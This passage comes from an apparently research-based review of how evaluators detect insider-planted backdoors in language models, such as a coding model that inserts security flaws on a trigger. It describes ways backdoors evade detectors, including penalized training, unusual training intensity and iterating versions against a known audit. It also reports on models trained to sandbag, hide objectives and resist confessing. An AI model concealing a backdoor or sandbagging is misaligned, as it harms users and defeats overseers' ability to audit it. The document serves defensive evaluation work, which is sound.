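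On ordinary measures, this training confined the behavior fairly well. In a LessWrong forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that most models kept refusing harmful requests when the single-token trigger was absent, and that scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, scores ranged from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than those of models trained on clean data. Many of the models had also become easy to jailbreak, meaning that a wide variety of other tokens could make them drop their refusals. This susceptibility is a useful warning sign that someone has tampered with a model, but it makes the trigger itself harder to find.

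One search method, the token look-up, inserts candidate tokens one at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the payload appears. Hughes and colleagues report that it recovers the planted trigger wherever the backdoor works well. However, they had added the trigger to the pool of about 24,000 random tokens, so the experiment shows that the method can rank a trigger highly when it is already in the pool, but not that it can find one without that help. The trigger did not always rank highly, either. In Qwen3-4B, it landed in the middle of the ranking because so many other tokens also produced the payload.

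The look-up takes 3.6 million queries, which exceeds the budget in the running example. An evaluator could first try each of the 24,000 tokens on 20 prompts, using 480,000 queries, and spend the rest of the budget on the most promising tokens. But if the trigger is two tokens long, there are 576 million ordered pairs to search.

An evaluator with access to the weights can also calculate which change to a prompt would make the payload more likely, make that change and repeat. This gradient-guided search never recovered the planted trigger and instead kept finding generic jailbreaks, which produce the same harmful answers through a different mechanism. A refined version that also tried to suppress the model's internal tendency to refuse found stronger jailbreaks, but no triggers. Hughes and colleagues report that a third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It measures how sharply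 each token disrupts the weights that normally produce refusals, on the theory that a planted trigger disrupts them more than a jailbreak does.

The coding model would probably pose a similar problem. An evaluator who searches for prompts that lead to insecure code will find many that have nothing to do with the backdoor, such as requests for a quick demonstration without input checks.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. Models contain countless harmless conditions that work like triggers, such as the words "Respond Spanish:", which switch the language of the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that their scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of its first three steps. The fourth step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for vulnerable code, which match the two payloads they had planted.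 To catch a model that slants its political advice, an evaluator would need a third score. The evaluator of the coding model is in a fairly good position because they know the payload is a security flaw, even if they don't know its exact kind.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted original model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of this effect comes from the original model, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of that model. A token that stands out only in the suspect is likely to be part of the trigger.

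For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar penalized high scores during training, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The results also don't extend much beyond models with a billion parameters, and the evaluator needs the original model.

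Khilar also cites a result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. Gradient-based methods found about 16% of them, roughly as many as contestants could find by sampling sentences at random.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A model's explanations of its answers may also reveal a backdoor. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studies models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and give a short reason. In a typical attack, a hidden phrase makes the model choose one category whatever the text says. The attacker has trained the model to choose that category but not to justify the choice, so the reason it gives often has little to do with the text.

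Their main method measures this with simple word matching. It scores the reason in two ways, by the share of its content words that occur in the input and by comparing it with each clause of the input, and keeps the higher score. A low score makes the input suspicious. The evaluator uses 256 clean inputs to set a threshold that should flag about 5% of clean inputs.

Liu and Zou tested two models with 7 billion parameters on five datasets and four types of attack. In 39 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 10% of the triggered inputs both passed the check and were assigned the attacker's category. In the other combination, about half did. The check never flagged more than 3.7% of clean inputs.

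The method failed when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible reasons. On the one dataset where Liu and Zou tried this, the AUROC fell to 0.37–0.57, about as good as guessing or worse. A second method also relies on what the compromised model says about its own decision. It asks the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether the model chooses the same category when it sees only the quotation or only part of the text. This raised the AUROC to 0.63–0.67, but with a threshold that flags 10% of clean inputs, it still missed 46% to 63% of the attacks.

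Explanations do not help the evaluator find a trigger, because the method checks each input as it arrives. The chance of detection per query is ε · f · d, and the method can raise d, the chance of recognizing the payload, but not ε. It is better suited to monitoring real traffic, where requests containing the trigger eventually appear. Liu and Zou tested only classifiers and caution against applying their results to open-ended generation, so the method's value for code is unknown.

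The methods make different demands on the evaluator.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized triggers | Weights | A way to score the payload |
| Self-feeding loop | Queries only | A way to recognize the payload |
| Token look-up | Queries only | A known payload and a list of candidates |
| Gradient-guided search | Weights | A known payload |
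| Comparing weights | Weights | The original model and several clean fine-tuned versions |
| Checking explanations | Queries only | Clean inputs and a model that gives reasons |

### Investigator agents

Evaluators can automate the search with an investigator agent, a language model that questions the suspect model, guesses what that model is hiding, and writes new prompts to test those guesses. The agent can follow many more leads than a person can, but it depends on the same signals.

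This work follows the pattern of an auditing game that Anthropic ran, in which four teams of human investigators examined a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in the reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. Anthropic later released a replica based on an open model with 70 billion parameters so that others could test auditing methods on it.

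A hidden objective of this kind can influence many ordinary conversations, so one odd answer can lead an investigator to another. The coding model offers far fewer leads. An agent might well notice that flaws cluster around trigger A's topic and confirm it with a few dozen requests. With trigger B, it would see nothing unusual until all three conditions were met, unless the flaws also appeared when only two were. With trigger C, asking more questions would not help, but an agent that could collect and sort leaked training text would have a real chance of finding the trigger.

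### Recovering trigger C

To train a model to respond to a secret string, the insider has to include that string in the training examples. If the model memorized those examples, the evaluator's chance of finding the string depends on how often the model recites it, not on how many strings are possible. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the texts the model leaks from its training contains the string. The 510 texts that Bullwinkel and colleagues collect from each model would have a 40% chance of including it, and 2,995 texts would have a 95% chance. Trigger C would then be as easy to come across as trigger A. With a million leaked texts, a rate of 3 in a million would be enough for a 95% chance.

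The evaluator would still have to recognize the string among the many random-looking identifiers in leaked code. A 16-character string that recurs in otherwise unrelated requests is a good candidate. If 10,000 candidates remain, the evaluator can add each one to 20 ordinary requests, for a total of 200,000 prompts. If the flaw always appears with the trigger and the judge always recognizes it, the true string will produce 20 flawed programs out of 20. With an accidental flaw rate of 29.5%, a harmless string has about a 1 in 40 billion chance of doing the same.

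This plan depends on the model reciting the string, and neither trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted was random. An insider could make recitation less likely by using fewer examples, or by training the finished model to produce other text in response to the bare marker. An insider who can edit the weights directly might build in a check that recognizes the string without storing it, much as websites check passwords without keeping them in readable form. Khilar cites proofs that attackers who construct the weights can hide backdoors in certain neural networks from any efficient auditor, even one with full access to the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that ordinary training cannot achieve this, because someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can teach a model to recognize. If so, the trigger in the running example could be reconstructed, since the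 insider planted the backdoor by training, but no one has yet shown that a practical search would find it in a large model.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a random test that finds nothing, because the evaluator chose prompts that seemed likely to expose a backdoor instead of sampling ordinary requests at random. The rule of three therefore does not apply, and we cannot use even a million failed attempts to provoke the payload to set an upper limit on how often customers will encounter it.

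What matters is how likely the search was to succeed. The likelihood ratio of a failed search is

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

where q1 is the detection rate and q0 the false-alarm rate. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 1% suspicion and uses a method with no false alarms. If the method detects 36 of 41 backdoors like this one, a failed search lowers the suspicion to 0.12%. If it can't detect this kind of backdoor at all, the suspicion stays at 1%.

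When q1 is unknown, the evaluator has to average over the possibilities. With even odds on those two cases, a failed search lowers the suspicion to 0.56%. Repeating the search hardly helps, because if the method cannot find the trigger, it will fail every time. Even if repeated searches were independent whenever the method works, ten failures would lower the suspicion only to 0.50%. To get below that, the evaluator needs a method that misses different triggers, or evidence that the first method works on triggers of this kind.

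## Measuring how often the procedure catches planted backdoors

An evaluator can test whether a search finds a certain kind of trigger by running it on other models in which triggers of that kind have been planted. This takes a set of test models with known backdoors and a set of clean controls that went through similar training without one. Someone else should prepare both sets so that the evaluator can run the whole procedure without knowing which models have backdoors. The share of backdoored models that the procedure flags estimates its detection rate, q1, and the share of controls that it flags estimates its false-alarm rate, q0.

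### Deliberate faults in ordinary software

Programmers have long checked their test suites this way. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and changes one small thing in each, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The programmer runs the test suite on every altered copy, or mutant, and counts how many mutants fail. A clean run on the original program means more if the suite catches 900 of 1,000 mutants than if it catches 300. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and the programmer has to discard those mutants before counting.

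Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, worked out how much such a figure should affect our beliefs. They define testability as the probability that one test rejects a program, given that the program is faulty, for a stated input distribution and oracle. Other researchers had defined it as the probability that a faulty program fails, which doesn't account for the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. For a random prompt to the backdoored coding model, testability is ε · f · d.

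Let P be the probability, before testing, that the program has no faults, and let s be its testability. After n clean independent tests, the probability that it has none is

P / [P + (1 − s)^n · (1 − P)]

The chance that a model that passes a test is clean can be far from the test's confidence level. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. All 200 perfect programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has a 29% chance of being perfect, although someone might describe the tests as giving 95% confidence. If instead there were 10,000 models and 100 had a backdoor, about five backdoored models and all 9,900 clean ones would pass the same tests, so about 1 in 2,000 of the models that passed would have a backdoor.

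Testability is hard to measure because nobody can be sure of a faulty program's testability until they have found the faults, and by then they no longer need the figure. If the program has no faults, the figure describes faults that don't exist. Bertolino and Strigini did not trust estimates from simple planted faults in complex software, because many real failures there come from subtle mistakes that changing a single line does not imitate, such as two modules written with different assumptions about the data they exchange. They also pointed out that debugging tends to lower testability, because it removes the faults that are easiest to find first.

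### Why the false-alarm rate matters

A clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). The table applies this to a starting probability of 10%, which is high for an ordinary release but makes the differences easier to see.

| Detection rate (q1) | False-alarm rate (q0) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
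| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

All four procedures catch nine backdoored models in ten, but the last one is useless because it flags clean models just as often. For this reason, Kaur argues against judging a procedure by its attack success rate, a figure red teams commonly report. For example, if a red team counted every insecure program as a success, it would succeed against practically any coding model, since clean models write insecure code too, and its successes would not be evidence of a backdoor.

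A procedure that separates the two groups well is much more efficient than random prompting. Kaur calculates that a single campaign with q1 = 90% and q0 = 10% provides as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts used to tell whether a model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000.

### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

In a test with random prompts, each prompt is a trial. In an adaptive search, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the evaluator chooses each prompt based on the earlier answers. If an expert sends a hundred such prompts, counting each as a trial would turn a likelihood ratio of 1/9 into (1/9)^100, or less than 1 in 10^95, which no search could justify. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt.

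For n such campaigns, Kaur raises the ratio to the power n. With q1 = 90% and no false alarms, five campaigns that find nothing would cut the odds of a backdoor to 1/100,000 of their earlier value. But this assumes that each campaign has a 90% chance of catching any backdoor, and repetition does not help with triggers that the procedure cannot find. Researchers can check for such triggers by running several campaigns on each planted model and seeing whether the misses fall on the same models.

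### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose the evaluator of the coding model runs the procedure on 20 planted models and 20 controls, and it catches 18 of the planted models and flags none of the controls. The estimate of q1 is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Across that range, a clean result on the real model could lower a 10% suspicion to between 0.1% and 3.4%. If the evaluator treats every value of q1 as equally likely beforehand, the average chance of a miss is (2 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 14%, and the suspicion falls to 1.5%.

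The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. A rate that high would hardly change the value of a clean result, but it would make an alarm much weaker evidence of a backdoor. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by q1/q0, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 10% to only 37%, so the evaluator would have to confirm the trigger with new prompts before accusing anyone.

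More planted models would narrow the range. If the procedure caught 180 of 200, the interval would run from 85% to 94%. Even a perfect score on 20 models is compatible with a miss rate of 17%, so testing on 20 models cannot show that a clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor by more than a factor of about six. These figures assume the backdoors were made independently. Twenty backdoors made from one recipe with different trigger words would provide much less information.

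### Results from auditing games

Few researchers have measured both rates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in March 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how teams differed on one hidden objective, not how often a team would find others.

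Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean controls and made them hard to tell from the targets. A red team trained five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests, and the other three were benign but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. In the first phase, a blue team that did not know which models sandbagged caught one of the two but also flagged all three benign models, so it classified one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

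The first-phase results would put q1 at 50% and q0 at 100%, so a flag would have been mild evidence that a model was benign. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from them. But if the game had not included controls, the blue team's eagerness to flag models would have looked like skill at detecting backdoors.

### AuditBench

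Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test bed of 56 models, each with 70 billion parameters. It covers 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and criticizing AI regulation. For each behavior, they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

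The last column below shows how a failed search would change a 10% estimated probability that a model has a backdoor, if success meant detecting a backdoor and the agent never raised a false alarm.

| Models and tools | Success rate | Suspicion after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |
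| Hardest models, average over all tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The best tool had a helper model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The easiest models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations, followed by training that explicitly penalized confessions. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an evaluator who had measured the best tool only on the easiest models would have trusted it far too much.

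The last column is a best case because the agent knew it was looking for a planted behavior and always had to finish with ten guesses. It would presumably make ten guesses about a clean model too, so an evaluator using it as a detector would need a rule for when to raise an alarm, and would have to test that rule on clean models.

The average also mixes very different behaviors. Flattery appears in ordinary conversations, so an agent can notice it without meeting any special condition. The behavior closest to a backdoor with trigger A is giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaving normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.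 For the coding model, the relevant q1 is the rate for planted models with similar triggers, which could be near zero even if the average over all behaviors is high.

Some tools made the search worse. One altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, and the success rate with this tool was 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

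### Attacks that work equally well on clean models

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how misleading confessions can be in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They planted five behaviors in copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, including ignoring dangers the user had mentioned and leaving long tasks unfinished. The trigger was an opening instruction saying that nobody would review the answers. Each planted model had a matching control that saw the same instructions in training but learned to always answer well.

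They then tried ten attacks on all ten models, collecting 100 answers for each attack on each model. Five attacks began the model's answer with a partial confession for it to finish. The other five gave it an unfinished report about an assistant with the hidden behavior. A judge counted an answer as a leak if it admitted the behavior, described it clearly or offered a plausible explanation for it. The planted models and their controls leaked at indistinguishable rates.

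The rates q1 and q0 were equal, so neither a leak nor its absence was evidence about whether a model had a hidden behavior. This is not surprising, because the attacks asked a model why it does something and supplied the first half of the answer, and a clean model can complete the sentence just as fluently. Without controls, a red team could have reported each leak as the discovery of a hidden behavior. None of the attacks used the actual trigger, so the experiment does not show that behavioral tests in general are useless on these models. An evaluator who thought to tell the model that nobody would check its answers would probably have seen the behavior.

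Kane and colleagues propose a method that does not require knowing the trigger. They train the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior but let the training change only a small part of the weights, often 3% to 10%. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form learns to show it everywhere faster than a control does. This difference in speed separated all five planted models from their controls. With only five models, the interval for q1 extends down to 48%, and they state that they have not established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates. The tester must also be able to train the model and have examples of the right payload, which for the coding model would be programs with the right sort of flaw.

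They also tried the method on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, after checking which ones had the planted behavior. To qualify, a model had to show the behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts that should bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven of 13 passed. The other six resemble mutants whose altered line makes little difference, and counting them as misses would have unfairly lowered the method's score. But the check can also make a method look better than it is by removing subtle behaviors. One of the six excluded models was meant to have the slight preference for Russia's interests, and a real attacker might well want a payload that subtle.

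### Whether planted models are too easy

Anyone who relies on a measured q1 has to assume that real backdoors are about as hard to find as planted ones. Researchers usually plant backdoors in the most convenient way that works, but attackers have a reason to make theirs hard to find.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They used three detectors that examine a model's weights or calculate from them which trigger would change its answers. The detectors did fairly well on a public set of 140 models, half of them backdoored, that classify text as positive or negative. This is one of the few cases where both rates were measured, and the last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

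| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (q1) | Clean models flagged (q0) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Suspicion afterwards, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.37 | 4.0% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.31 | 3.3% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors and varied only how intensely the model learned them. In some models, they used few poisoned examples and stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked. In others, they trained much longer and with larger steps than usual. Both approaches made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, so a clean result from it would be no evidence that a model lacked that kind of backdoor.

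They found that the detectors missed backdoors for different reasons after light and heavy training. After light training, the search could still find the trigger, but the model's response was too weak for the detector to flag it. After heavy training, the model reacted only to the exact trigger, so nearby guesses produced no signal to guide the search. The attacker needed only to choose unusual training settings and did not have to know how the detectors worked.

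The 2025 version by Yan and colleagues reaches the same conclusion. But its experiments used one small model that sorts text into two categories, and the detectors needed the model's weights, so the drop from 100% to 0% does not apply to prompt-based searches of a large coding model. AuditBench provides some evidence closer to that case, and there too the training method greatly changed the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

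This objection matters much more for high detection rates than for low ones. If a search misses most backdoors that researchers planted without trying to hide them, there is little reason to expect it to catch a careful insider. A high rate is evidence only about attackers no better than the people who built the test models. The evaluator can strengthen that evidence by having a separate team build the test models with different triggers and training settings. That team should know the search method and have time to work against it. The report should then give q1 for the hardest group as well as the average. If the procedure still catches 18 of the team's 20 models, an attacker would need a better method than the ones the team tried.

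Even that figure assumes that the attacker cannot test backdoors against the procedure in advance. Suppose an insider can run the company's procedure in private, and each new version of the backdoor has an independent 10% chance of passing. An insider who makes 22 versions has about a 90% chance of getting at least one that passes, and will release that one. The procedure therefore catches this insider only about 10% of the time, even though it catches any single version 90% of the time. The insider benefits from the same selection that lowers testability during debugging. To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep the whole procedure, not just the prompts, from the training team.

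### How far clean results can lower suspicion

Let π be the probability of a backdoor before testing, and let u be the share of plausible triggers that the procedure can never find, weighted by how likely an attacker is to use them. Endless testing would expose every backdoor within reach. After an endless clean result, the remaining possibilities are a clean model, with probability 1 − π, and a backdoor out of reach, with probability πu. If the procedure raises no false alarms, the remaining suspicion is

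πu / (1 − π + πu)

With a 10% suspicion and 30% of triggers out of reach, this is 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%.

| Suspicion before testing (π) | 10% of triggers out of reach | 30% out of reach | 50% out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Clean results can't reduce the odds of a backdoor below u times their original value. If the tests can't reach 30% of plausible triggers, the odds can't fall below 30% of what they were.

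A single clean campaign may achieve most of the reduction in suspicion that repeated campaigns can. Suppose u, the share of backdoors beyond the procedure's reach, is 30%, and the procedure catches 90% of the rest. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, and one clean campaign lowers the suspicion from 10% to 3.9%. Endless further clean campaigns would lower it only to 3.2%. If the evaluator instead extended the procedure's reach so that u fell to 10%, one clean campaign with the same 90% catch rate would lower the suspicion from 10% to 2.1%.

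Nobody can measure u directly, because it depends on what attackers would choose. An evaluator can make it explicit by listing the kinds of trigger an insider might use and marking those not yet tested with a planted model. A random string like trigger C is out of reach for a procedure that only sends prompts. An evaluator who thinks a competent insider would almost certainly use such a string should set u close to 1, and a clean result then barely lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor.

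### The probability that software has no faults

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar choice between estimating how often a program fails and estimating the probability that it has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue for using both. A program without faults never fails, so if there is a 90% probability that a program is fault-free, there is at least a 90% probability that it will never fail. An assessor relying on a failure rate alone would need to show that the program fails at most about once in 100,000 uses to get the same assurance for just 10,000 uses.

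The probability that a model is free of faults also applies however the model is used. A 90% probability that it has no backdoor applies whether the requests come from an ordinary customer or from an attacker who has trigger C.

Strigini and Povyakalo show how to combine this probability with clean tests without guessing how likely each failure rate is. Let P be the probability that the program is fault-free, and suppose that if it is faulty, it fails with probability q on each use. After n clean tests, the probability of t further uses without failure is

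[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The evaluator uses the worst value of q, which lies between values high enough for the tests to have exposed the fault and values so low that the fault would hardly matter. With P = 90% and a million clean prompts, the probability that the next million ordinary requests are clean is at least 97.4%. But the coding service handles 100 million requests a day, and the lower bound for a full day is only 90.5%. Over longer periods, it falls toward the 90% that the evaluator believed before running any tests.

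That belief has to come from other evidence. For ordinary software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest records of how the same organization built earlier products, or evidence of how many faults its checks usually catch. For a language model, the equivalent would be the company's access records. Such evidence never gives certainty, because an earlier product that seems fault-free may have faults that extensive scrutiny missed. A public model that researchers use as a clean control may also have an unnoticed backdoor, and correctly flagging it would then count as a false alarm.

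### What a report should state

Kaur proposes a ladder of claims to keep companies from saying more than their tests support. The lowest rung is an upper bound on the harm rate, which a clean test of any size can provide. Higher rungs require enough prompts to halve the odds of an unsafe model, to keep the chance of missing the harm below 5%, or to divide the odds by 10 or by 100. A company that gets a clean result from the 520 prompts of AdvBench may claim a tenfold reduction for a harm that would occur once in 100 prompts. For a harm that would occur once in 10,000 prompts, it may claim only that the rate is below 1 in 174. A million random prompts to the coding model support the highest claim for trigger A but only the lowest for trigger B, because halving the odds of B takes 5.5 million prompts.

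Kaur also provides a 22-entry reporting template, which includes the unit of a trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, q0, q1, the control used to measure q1, and the strongest claim the test supports. For hidden triggers, the template also needs the kinds of trigger in the planted models and the assumed share out of reach. A short version for the coding model might look like this.

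| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | An insider has trained the model to insert a security flaw when a trigger holds |
| Random test | 1,000,000 independent ordinary requests with no recognized payload; if the judge recognizes one planted flaw in five, the payload rate is below 15 in a million with 95% confidence |
| Adversarial test | One campaign, which found no backdoor |
| Detection rate (q1) | 18 of 20 planted models (68% to 99%), built by a separate team that knew the method |
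| Triggers in the planted models | Topics, and combinations of up to three ordinary conditions |
| False-alarm rate (q0) | 0 of 20 controls (at most 17%) |
| Likelihood ratio within reach | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.32) |
| Assumed share of triggers out of reach (u) | 30%, mainly secret strings and customer names |
| Claim | The adversarial test lowers a 10% suspicion to about 4%; neither test rules out a secret string |

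Where no practical amount of testing can settle the question, Kaur wants the report to state this and name the other evidence the company relies on. For trigger C, that evidence could come from an independent check of the training records or a search of the weights.

Published reports appear to fall well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Companies routinely build models known to have a dangerous ability, but almost none publish how often their red team's procedure succeeds on them. At least one of the nine documents dates from 2023, and the review covers harmful outputs in general, so it does not establish how companies test for planted triggers today. But if a company reports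 only that its red team found no backdoor in the system card (the document describing a new model's tests), readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. The company could report the same result whether the procedure catches 18 of 20 models with planted backdoors or none of them.
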